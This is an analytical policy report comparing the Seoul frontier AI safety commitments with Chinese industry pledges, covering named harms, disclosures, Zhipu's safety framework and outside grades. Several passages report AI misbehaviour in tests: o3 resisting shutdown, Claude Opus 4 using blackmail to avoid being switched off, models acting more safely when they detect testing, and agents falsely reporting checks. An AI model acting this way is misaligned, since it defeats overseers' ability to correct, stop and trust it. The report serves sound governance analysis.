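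CAICT's report doesn't name any of the 18 companies or quote their entries. It doesn't specify what CAICT asked them to disclose, beyond the six subjects of the pledge. The anonymous reader who disputed the article by Elmgren and colleagues counted DeepSeek among the companies that reported, but CAICT's report doesn't confirm or contradict this.

The entries appear to have been selective. At least four of the pledge's 22 signatories did not take part, and the 18 that did contributed an average of 2.4 practices each, although the pledge has six commitments. However, one practice can serve several commitments, and a detailed account of two measures may be more useful than a sentence on each of six.

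The CAICT report also describes what some signatories do. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure, its services and how people use them. Alibaba has set out compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Such details count as governance measures under Commitment V, but they show only that a company has rules. An outsider would also want to know whether the rules have ever delayed a product.

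CAICT promised "disclosure actions" in late July 2025, but its report six months later mentions no second round of disclosures. The report suggests the industry could use trial environments and outside partners to check that disclosures are true and that the measures work. This was still a plan in January 2026, so the 43 practices are best read as the companies' own claims.

### What the model documentation tells users

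Commitment V covers the disclosure of both capabilities and risks. Companies have a commercial reason to disclose capabilities, since these help to sell a model. Zhipu's documentation for GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, for example, reports test scores but very little about dangers.

Alibaba does somewhat better on risk. The Future of Life Institute credits it with being more open than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Disclosing this is more useful than a standard warning about inaccurate answers, because ordinary users are unlikely to notice misalignment themselves. In its list of recent progress, the institute calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers but has no entry for DeepSeek.

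The institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D and DeepSeek a D-minus for sharing information. A company could keep every promise in Commitment V and still get a low grade, because the grades also depend on matters such as signing the Seoul pledge, answering the institute's survey and joining a reporting scheme of the G7, which China does not belong to.

The institute found no detailed behaviour specification for GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Such a document would tell users how the developer wants a model to act, for example which requests it should refuse and whose instructions come first. OpenAI has one of about 28,000 words, and Anthropic has one too, but the other four companies in the index had none either.

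Commitment V doesn't cover behaviour specifications, and a list of capabilities and limitations can't replace one. If a model refuses to explain how a poison works, its documentation may show that it can answer chemistry questions, but without a specification the user can't tell whether the refusal is a fault or what the developer intended.

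## Which harms and system behaviours the pledges name, and which they leave out

Companies that promise to test their models and report on them get little guidance from the pledges on which dangers to look for. The table covers nine harms that researchers and regulators often discuss. None of them appears in all three texts, and three are missing from every text: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks by AI, and deception by the model.

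### Nine harms in three texts

| Harm | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Cyberattack by AI | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Not named | Partly: "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots (VI) | Not named |
| Deception by the model | Not named | Not named | Not named |
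| Bias | Not named | "biases, discrimination" (VI) | Not named |
| Privacy | Not named | "user privacy" (III) | "user privacy" (III) |
| Data poisoning | Not named | Detect and deal with it (III) | Detect and deal with it (III) |
| Synthetic media | Ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images (best practices) | Not named | Not named |
| Misuse in general | "foreseeable use and misuse" (I) | Not named | "abuse" in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios (VI) |

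The cyberattack row is blank because no clause in either pledge mentions a model breaking into somebody else's network. Both pledges do contain promises on cybersecurity, but these only cover protecting the company's own computers and models from attackers.

Companies can't ignore a harm just because the pledges don't name it. Seoul's signatories have to deal with every "severe" risk, which obviously includes help with a biological weapon. But the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments uses the word "severe" three times without giving an example, so each company has to list the severe risks itself in its safety framework.

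A signatory's own policy can cover behaviour that the Seoul text never raises, such as deception. Google signed in Seoul, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. The framework addresses both misuse and deceptive alignment, where a model hides its aims.

Leaving the list to the companies lets them add new dangers without renegotiating the pledge, but it also keeps the pledge vague for any company that publishes no framework. Zhipu, which hasn't published one, has promised to manage severe risks without saying which risks it considers severe.

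### The governments' own list

The governments at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific than the companies. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers issued a day after the companies' announcement, describes two groups of severe risk. A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could "evade human oversight" by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

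For the second group, the ministers refer to a model's "capability or propensity", meaning what it can do or what it tends to do. A model that can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one has the capability to lie, while one that lies to its operator about whether it finished a task also has the propensity, which is more worrying. Many tests of dangerous capabilities measure only what a model can do.

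The ministers' statement would fill three of the four blank rows at the top of Seoul's column. Its list also omits the fourth, cyberattacks by AI.

The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, lists 27 nations and the European Union as joining the statement, but not China. Chinese representatives attended in person and took part in that day's safety discussions, and the press release gives no reason for China's absence from the list. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, so it had no general objection to joint statements on AI risk.

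China's absence from the ministerial statement affects how Chinese companies can interpret the Seoul commitments. Under those commitments, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. If the ministerial statement counts as such an agreement, 17 of the 20 signatories have a list of severe risks approved by their home governments. The other three are the Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. A company could object that the statement is a declaration of intent and contains no thresholds yet, but Mistral or Samsung would still find it hard to argue that biological weapons fall outside "severe risks".

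Later rules for Western companies name more of the harms and system behaviours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these rules with the Chinese system. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law explicitly covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds harmful manipulation to a similar list. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding EU law.

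### Commitment VI: bias, robots and "uncontrollable elements"

In Commitment VI of the China AI Industry Alliance text, companies promise to assess risks in "cutting-edge application domains". Its examples of these risks are "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot). This is the only passage in the three texts that comes close to mentioning loss of control.

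The phrase "uncontrollable elements" could describe a delivery robot that doesn't brake in time, an agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction, or an agent that works around an attempt to shut it down. Researchers usually mean only the last when they write about losing control of AI. The first two are ordinary faults, though they can be dangerous.

The phrase is also part of a commitment to do research. In the headline of Commitment VI, companies promise to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research", and the sentence on agents and robots uses the verb "assess". Suppose a company discovers that its warehouse robot sometimes keeps moving for two seconds after a worker presses the stop button. If it studies the fault and publishes the results, it has kept Commitment VI, even if it sells the robot unchanged. The process in Commitment I would not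 necessarily stop the sale either.

Bias gets the same treatment, in a sentence that ties it to new kinds of application. CAICT mentions an American class action against the software company Workday, whose AI recruitment tool allegedly rejected applicants over 40 within seconds, hundreds of times. A tool that ranks job applications is not a robot and may not be an agent, so its maker could argue that Commitment VI does not apply. A fairer reading is that "such as" extends the commitment to other applications, but only cutting-edge ones.

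Still, the AIIA did well to single out agents in December 2024. CAICT's report describes how agents have since turned models from "language generators" into "task executors". A reader may notice an error in a text before acting on it, but an agent that makes the same error may already have sent an email or made a payment. The Seoul text covers "models or systems" in general and does not mention agents or robots.

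### What the 2025 version changed

CAICT presented the 2025 version at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an industrial research centre. CAICT's notice, published with CnAISDA's text, mentions additions on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, but not that the same revision removed references to bias, discrimination, uncontrollable elements, agents and embodied intelligence from Commitment VI.

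The new Commitment VI begins with the beneficial uses of AI and the publication of research, both already in the December text. In a new sentence, companies promise to strengthen their assessment of 滥用风险 ("risks related to the abuse of AI systems" in the official English) in frontier fields and to guard against potential misuse in 高危场景 ("high-risk scenarios").

Chinese officials apply the word 滥用 (misuse or abuse) to very different things. CAICT uses it for the mass production of false information and for the criminal use of open-source models. The internet regulator's 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI technology also has the word in its title. A company could not tell from the word alone whether it refers to minor harms, such as fake product photographs, or severe ones, such as nerve gas.

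The Chinese phrase 高危场景 narrows the meaning. 高危 is closer to "high-danger" than to "high-risk", and CAICT's January 2026 report refers to "chemistry, biology and other high-danger fields" (化学、生物等高危领域) in a passage on testing models for hidden abilities. CAICT led the work on the 2025 text, so its usage is good evidence that the new sentence covers weapons. Zhang and colleagues similarly read the English version as "a possible nod" to preventing catastrophic misuse. But neither language version defines the term, so a company can argue for a narrower reading.

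The phrase "frontier fields" (前沿领域) is harder to interpret because it appears here without examples. It could mean new kinds of AI, as it did in the December text, which gave agents and robots as examples. It could also mean advanced sciences in which people use AI, such as gene editing.

In December, the companies promised to assess risks. In the revision, they also promise to "prevent" them, both in the headline and in the new sentence. The Chinese verb, 防范, means "guard against", which is slightly weaker than "prevent" because it doesn't imply success, but it still goes beyond research.

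The bigger change is in who or what causes the harm. The December sentence covered systems that fail during proper use, such as a household robot that ignores its stop button. The new one instead covers people who misuse a system, for example by using a model to plan the release of a pathogen. The new headline's promise to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields" is broad enough to include the robot, but the details beneath it no longer mention failures of that kind.

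The December 2024 sentence named three faults and two technologies but committed companies only to research. The 2025 revision names one kind of harm and no technology, but it commits companies to act. This is an improvement for weapons but a step back for agents and robots. The drafters could have avoided the step back by keeping the old sentence and adding the one on misuse.

The loss may matter less in practice, because it is unclear which wording the companies follow. In January 2026 CAICT still counted its 22 signatories under the title of the December pledge, and the July 2025 disclosures covered the six December commitments. But Zhang and colleagues describe the five newest companies as signatories of the 2025 version. CAICT didn't explain in its notice whether companies that signed the old version have to sign the new one.

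A later Chinese pledge does cover agents, but its subject is narrower. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud arm and 27 other companies signed a China Internet Association pact in July 2026 on how agents collect, process and use personal data. An agent that reads its user's messages to book a restaurant needs such rules, but they do not address what happens if it keeps acting after the user tells it to stop.

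### The seventh commitment

The 2025 version adds Commitment VII, on international cooperation, but it names no new danger from AI systems. Companies promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety and to share experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and preventing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to help close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), the gap between people or countries that can use AI well and those that cannot.

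The promise to share experience is more specific than Seoul's "work toward information sharing" because it at least identifies the subject, but it would be easy to keep. A company that describes its red-teaming at a conference once a year has taken part in a discussion and shared experience. The promise does not require it to warn a foreign competitor about a flaw that affects both their models.

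The second half resembles a passage in the ministerial statement that China did not join. The ministers promised to promote AI education and digital literacy and help bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries". This part of the Chinese text would therefore have been uncontroversial in Seoul, though the similarity doesn't show that CAICT borrowed from the statement, because these themes are common in diplomacy.

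The new commitment suits CnAISDA, the organisation that launched it. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and they saw few signs that it would test models or impose binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. They also noted that several of its leading experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, which could explain why misuse in dangerous fields was added to the text at the same time.

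The English translation makes the text look slightly more international than it is. In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is key to winning 社会信任, the trust of society, which becomes "the trust of the international community" in English. The translation also adds the word "global" to the divide that companies want to close.

### What the pledges ask of the model itself

Most of the promises describe what a company will do. Very few describe how its model should behave.

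| Subject of the promise | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Roles and resources (VI); protection against theft | Responsible leader and teams (I); emergency plan (IV) |
| Its procedures | Assessment, thresholds and mitigation (I–IV); red-teaming; disclosure (VII, VIII) | Risk management (I); testing (II); data protection (III); disclosure (V) |
| The model's behaviour and output | "modifying system behaviours" (III); marks on AI-generated sound and images | Reliability (II); no unauthorised output of protected data (III) |
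| Research and purpose | Societal risks; the world's greatest challenges | Frontier applications; "AI for good" (VI) |

The 2025 version adds nothing to the third row.

Reliability is one of the aims of testing in Commitment II. A reliable model performs a task correctly and consistently, even when a user phrases a question differently. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model is honest. Suppose an agent writes good software in 99 cases out of 100 and in the remaining case falsely claims to have checked its work. Testers who examined only the finished software would record 99% reliability and miss the false claim. To catch it, they would also have to compare the agent's report with what it had done.

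The only direct prohibition on a model's output concerns **protected data**. The December English text forbids "unauthorized" outputs, while the Chinese wording of the 2025 version forbids outputs that are 非法, literally "illegal".

"Illegal" and "unauthorised" could lead to different results. If a firm's chatbot showed an employee the minutes of a board meeting that only directors may read, the disclosure would be unauthorised but might not break any law. If it broke none, the Chinese text, read literally, would permit it. That reading is probably too literal, because Chinese programmers often use 非法 ("illegal") loosely, much as English error messages refer to an "illegal character", and the same sentence allows access to the data only with authorisation. "Unauthorised" is a reasonable translation of what the drafters seem to have meant.

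Seoul's commitment III lists "modifying system behaviours" as an example of how to reduce risk, but it does not specify which behaviours to change or what the model should do instead. A company could keep a risk below its threshold without changing the model's behaviour, for instance by giving a dangerous model only to a few vetted laboratories.

The Chinese preamble also contains two general aims, "people-centered" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善). They apply to the use of AI as a whole, so a hospital could use a model for a good purpose even if the model sometimes misled its doctors. The English promise to "ensure" that applications "always" remain people-centred is stronger than the 2025 Chinese version, in which companies only "promote" (促进) this.

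None of the three texts requires a model to be honest, to refuse dangerous requests, or to let people correct it or shut it down. Zhang and colleagues quote the December pledge as promising "alignment checks", which would test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that phrase isn't in the English copy of the December text or anywhere in the 2025 version. It probably comes from a different document.

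CAICT knows about the missing behaviours, since its January 2026 report describes tests for them on American models from 2025. In one test, by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to stop the testers from switching it off. These results show that a developer can't assume its model will accept a shutdown, but the testers had set up the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often it would happen in normal use.

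The same report cites research in which large reasoning models behaved more safely during tests than at other times. Both pledges rely heavily on testing, but if a model can tell that it is being tested, a good result doesn't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

CAICT discusses three ways to deal with this:

- Testers can mislead the model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, so that it can't adjust its behaviour to the situation.
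- They can disguise a test of a dangerous ability as an ordinary task.
- They can monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, in case the two don't match.

A signatory could use all three in its red-teaming under Commitment II, but the commitment doesn't ask for any of them.

It makes sense for a pledge to focus on what a company does, because a company can decide to appoint a safety leader but can't guarantee that its model will never lie. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, for example by showing it pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that it learns to prefer the safe ones. CAICT recommends this method, but it doesn't always work.

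Companies could have promised to train their models to be honest, refuse dangerous requests and accept shutdown, and to publish how often the models fail. Outsiders can check such promises more easily than most of the other pledges. A university laboratory can download GLM-5.2 and count how often it complies with dangerous requests, as CAISI did, but it can't check whether Zhipu's safety team has enough staff.

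### Do Chinese rules fill the gaps?

The main explanation for the gaps in the Chinese pledge is that the law already governs what AI services produce, so a clause on behaviour would only repeat existing duties. These rules are extensive. The test that public chatbots must pass before registration comes from the 2023 measures on generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues summarise the measures as covering forbidden content, discrimination, individual rights, transparency and reliability.

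Providers also have duties after launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Article 14 of the measures requires a provider that detects illegal content or misuse to stop the output promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Separate deepfake rules, in force since January 2023, require providers to remove illegal or harmful synthetic content, keep records and report the incident.

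A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 categories of risk, from forbidden content to unreliable service, and sets numerical thresholds for the tests. It came out four months after the December pledge, so it can't explain the gaps in that text by itself, but developers already had to pass similar tests based on an earlier document.

These rules explain some gaps well, most clearly the one on synthetic media. They also partly explain the lack of a clause on refusing dangerous requests. Bomb-making instructions would presumably count as illegal content, so a provider whose chatbot gives them out already faces legal trouble.

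However, a wish to avoid repeating the law doesn't explain the overall pattern. Drafters with that aim would have left out privacy and discrimination, which the 2023 measures already covered, but the December pledge names both. They would also have had more reason to include biological weapons and loss of control, which the binding rules address much less, but the pledge omits the first and barely touches on the second.

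A rule on outputs is poorly suited to preventing weapons development or loss of control. It applies when someone notices a forbidden answer, whereas companies are supposed to use Seoul's thresholds to determine before release whether a model could help build a weapon. Someone developing a weapon might also ask a hundred harmless-looking questions about laboratory equipment without getting an illegal answer. Loss of control need not involve forbidden text either, for example if an agent copies itself to another server.

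Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt frameworks like those of Google or Anthropic, which implies that existing rules don't already do this. They consider the standard's numerical thresholds a promising precedent because the thresholds show that Chinese regulators are willing to set measurable limits.

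The official documents that do cover weapons and loss of control are not binding. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024, three months before the AIIA's pledge.

| Document | Status | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Only as illegal content or misuse | Not covered as such |
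| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Not one of its main groups of risk | Not one of its main groups of risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (2024) | Guidance | Named, with measures on training data and end use | Named, without a specific remedy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Named in more detail | Named, with emergency stops |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers automated cyberattacks, and AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and attempts "to seize control from humans". Every harm in the first three rows of the table of pledges therefore appears in an official Chinese document that was already public when the companies signed.

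The framework pairs groups of risks with countermeasures, which show how much thought went into each danger. It recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training and improve their ability to trace how people use their systems. The section that corresponds to loss of control is much thinner. It recommends filtering data to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in government and other critical sectors, neither of which would do much about a system that was copying itself.

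Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, goes further. A new appendix says humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically, for instance when an agent begins to make hundreds of payments a minute, while one-click control lets a person stop it. Given the results of the shutdown tests that CAICT describes, both would have to work without the model's cooperation.

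The pledges lack these requirements on system behaviour. The framework is not a binding regulatory document, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so China Daily overstated its force by reporting that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control and value alignment. The framework may still lead to binding rules. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulation faster than the United States does.

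They also caution that the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect this to change. Official documents now discuss large-scale risks more, but a company that wants to know what it could be punished for will still look first at the rules on content.

The AIIA's pledge came after these documents, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its gaps. The gaps may instead come from the pledge's origins in CAICT's earlier work, which centred on other subjects. Each text reflects the priorities of the officials who organised it. Two bodies under the internet regulator produced the framework, with contributions from experts at many institutions, while CAICT belongs to the industry ministry.

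Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei, which had both signed the December pledge, contributed to version 2.0 of the framework. Both companies therefore helped with official advice on emergency stops for AI systems, which gives them less excuse for not promising to install such stops under the pledge.

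## What the signatories have done since

Only one promise in the two pledges has a deadline. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Zhipu had nearly nine months to write one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, three days before the summit, so their missing the deadline was excusable. But none of the three appears to have published a framework since.

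### Who published a framework

METR keeps a list of the signatories' frameworks. In the later of two copies from 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one.

| | Framework published | Something narrower | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
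| Joined by February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks. Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on a device, such as a phone.

All three Chinese signatories are in the last column, along with three of the seventeen others. Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time as MiniMax and 01.AI, so a late start doesn't fully explain the two Chinese companies' absence. METR's earlier copy listed no publication from Nvidia, but its later copy listed one.

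Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the pledge. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. American and European laws have since given developers other reasons to write and update such documents.

### Zhipu's changing answers

METR's list conflicts with what Zhipu reported in 2025. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, Zhipu described its safety framework as "Published & Implementation in progress", and the institute repeated this in a comparison of companies late in the year. In the 2026 survey, however, Zhipu chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the institute now lists the framework as unpublished.

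A mix-up between columns is unlikely. Zhipu is next to xAI and OpenAI in the 2025 table, and all three gave the same answer to this question. The institute's separate summary of the Seoul signatories confirms Zhipu's answer for 2026.

Some of Zhipu's other answers changed too.

| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
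| Retraining a model to test for dangerous abilities | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion, politics | Deceptive alignment and autonomy |
| Safety team | Confidential | Ten or more technical staff |
| Emergency measures | Four of the five listed | All five |
| Notifying outsiders of an unacceptable risk | Regulator only | Regulator only |
| Plan for controlling human-level AI | Internal, because its models are not at that level | Internal, because too much is still uncertain |

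Zhipu more likely had an internal framework that it was already applying than a published one that it later withdrew, since METR found no published framework in 2025. The survey had no option for a framework that was in use but unpublished, so "Published & Implementation in progress" and "No official Safety Framework published" would each have been only partly accurate. The options were the same in both years, so Zhipu may have read them more strictly the second time.

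Zhipu's answer about notifying outsiders supports this explanation. The institute asked whether companies had a written policy of telling the authorities when a model exceeds their "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which it defined as the level at which a company's own framework bars deployment. Zhipu answered both times that it would notify the regulator. If that is accurate, Zhipu has a threshold much like the ones in the Seoul text and has kept it private. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive details, but that exception can hardly cover the whole framework.

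The two answers on retraining could both be true, because they concern different models. If so, Zhipu tested its newer model for fewer dangers than its older one, dropping the tests on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

### Zhipu's internal rules

Zhipu AI (2026) described some of its internal rules in its first environmental, social and governance report, which its board approved on 27 March 2026. An ethics committee reviews models in advance, and written procedures cover models from the start of a project to retirement. Zhipu is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

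Many of these measures match the December 2024 commitments. Zhipu reports regular penetration tests, an in-house team that attacks its content controls, and a three-level plan for safety incidents. It encrypts data in transit as well as in storage, which is more than Commitment III requires.

The report is less relevant to the Seoul promise because its "red lines" concern uses of the technology, such as lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance that invades people's privacy. They don't limit how dangerous a model itself may be, which a Seoul threshold would do.

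Zhipu had roughly a thousand employees at the end of 2025. The company gave ten as the minimum size of its safety team, which would be about 1% of its staff.

Its answers on emergencies are more impressive. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu ticked all five measures on the institute's list:

- It can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours.
- It can quickly restrict what a model does, for example by switching off web browsing.
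- It held a full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named commander and staff on call day and night.
- It has round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks.

The live drill is the only addition since 2025. Zhipu's own report describes drills in November 2025 for data leaks, data tampering, a database break-in and phishing. These were useful for practicing ordinary computer security, but a dangerous model would be a different kind of emergency. The first two measures also work only on services that Zhipu controls, not on downloaded copies of its models.

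Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

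The signature is a sign of concern, but it doesn't commit Zhipu to anything. In its 2026 report, the company still describes its aim as matching or "even surpassing" human abilities in language, reasoning and vision. The two positions are compatible if Zhang wants a ban that binds everyone and intends to keep competing until there is one. Zhipu could, however, publish a threshold without waiting for its rivals.

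### How the institute graded the companies

The institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, three of which signed the December pledge. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
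| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of these grades. Zhipu, which signed, scored within 0.01 of Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral came last despite signing. The reviewers gave companies without a framework slight credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba also received a little credit for having safety teams.

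Zhipu and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade stayed the same. Zhipu's grade may have fallen partly because the company changed its answer about its framework.

The institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". For example, the evidence on incident reporting for each company consists of the same two Chinese regulations and includes nothing about the company's own conduct. The institute also criticises the companies for leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity". The criticism is fair as long as binding Chinese rules don't explicitly address frontier risks.

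The method has serious limits. The institute relies mainly on public documents and a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer. It admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, it has too little information to judge how well companies protect their model weights. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, so the gap between Zhipu and Alibaba isn't meaningful.

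Even the evidence sheets are not fully consistent. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute's summary lists implementation as in progress.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the publishing institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The seven reviewers included Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who welcomed the Seoul pledge, so the panel was not entirely Western.

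Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba could make the same complaint. It is partly fair about safeguards, but a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework. Zhipu's lack of one is the finding that depends least on the reviewers, since Zhipu reported it itself.

### The retreat from promises to pause

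The companies with the best grades have published frameworks but have weakened them. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding promises with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. METR lists three more versions by the end of May. The institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do.

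The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition. A company that developed or deployed such a model because a rival had done so would break the promise, unless it first raised its threshold and published its reasons. The argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a careless one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The missing Chinese frameworks would hinder such an agreement. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy and object to the changes, but they might not find out if Zhipu relaxed an internal threshold.

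### What could hold the Chinese companies to their word

Zhipu has faced criticism for its missing framework but no known penalty. The December pledge has no penalty for breaking it either, so any pressure to keep it has to come from the AIIA or the ministry behind it, or from the companies' concern for their reputations.

In his article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Singer describes the small number of Chinese signatories as a substantial limitation of the Seoul pledge. He argues that the ministry's backing gives the December pledge weight with Chinese companies, which may keep a voluntary promise because they expect it to become compulsory.

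The institute describes a similar mechanism in its notes on Chinese regulation. Recommended national standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the law. Companies also follow drafts early to stay in favour with officials, who can influence subsidies, pilot projects and government purchases. Companies that break binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, have a service suspended or lose a licence. If officials turned a clause of the pledge into a standard, a company that ignored it could eventually face those penalties.

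The argument is strongest for specific promises. A company can prepare for a draft standard with a 95% pass mark because it knows what to aim for, whereas a promise to set its own risk baseline can be met with any baseline. The ministry's support could lead companies to appoint safety leaders and run penetration tests, which the pledge specifies, but it is less likely to produce strict risk limits.

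The lack of a deadline weakens the December pledge further. After the Paris summit, METR could list the companies that had not published a framework, but nobody can make a similar list for the December pledge, because a signatory without a baseline can always say it is still working on one.

The alliance has so far applied little visible pressure. Signatories that did not take part in CAICT's July 2025 disclosures apparently remained listed, though taking part was probably optional. In its January 2026 report, CAICT wrote that industry "urgently needs" (亟需) a comprehensive and systematic framework for action on AI safety. It evidently considered the pledge it had drafted thirteen months earlier insufficient.

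Companies care about their reputations. Zhipu voluntarily answered the institute's survey in both years. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, but as the institute's chair he has an obvious interest in believing that.

Customers and investors seem less demanding. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports a test of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. The model refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, a worse result than in CAISI's test, where it refused some. Zhipu's market value nevertheless rose about ninefold in the six months after it went public, even though the company had not published a safety framework.

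The Hong Kong stock exchange has been more effective in getting information out of Zhipu. Less than three months after listing there, the company approved its first governance report, which follows the exchange's reporting code and contains more about Zhipu's safety procedures than the company had given the institute in 2025. The code doesn't require risk thresholds, but the report suggests that Zhipu can give a substantial account of its procedures when a body with power over it asks for one.

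### Has a company acted because of a pledge?

The clearest follow-through came in July 2025, when companies posted disclosures on the December pledge's website. But the companies may only have described what they were already doing, and no disclosure is known to have changed a product.

In its 2026 report, Zhipu mentions carrying out its "self-discipline commitments" on the ethics of technology (科技倫理自律承諾). This could refer to the December pledge, which is also framed as self-regulation, but in that passage Zhipu does not name a document or describe any decision that followed from the commitments.

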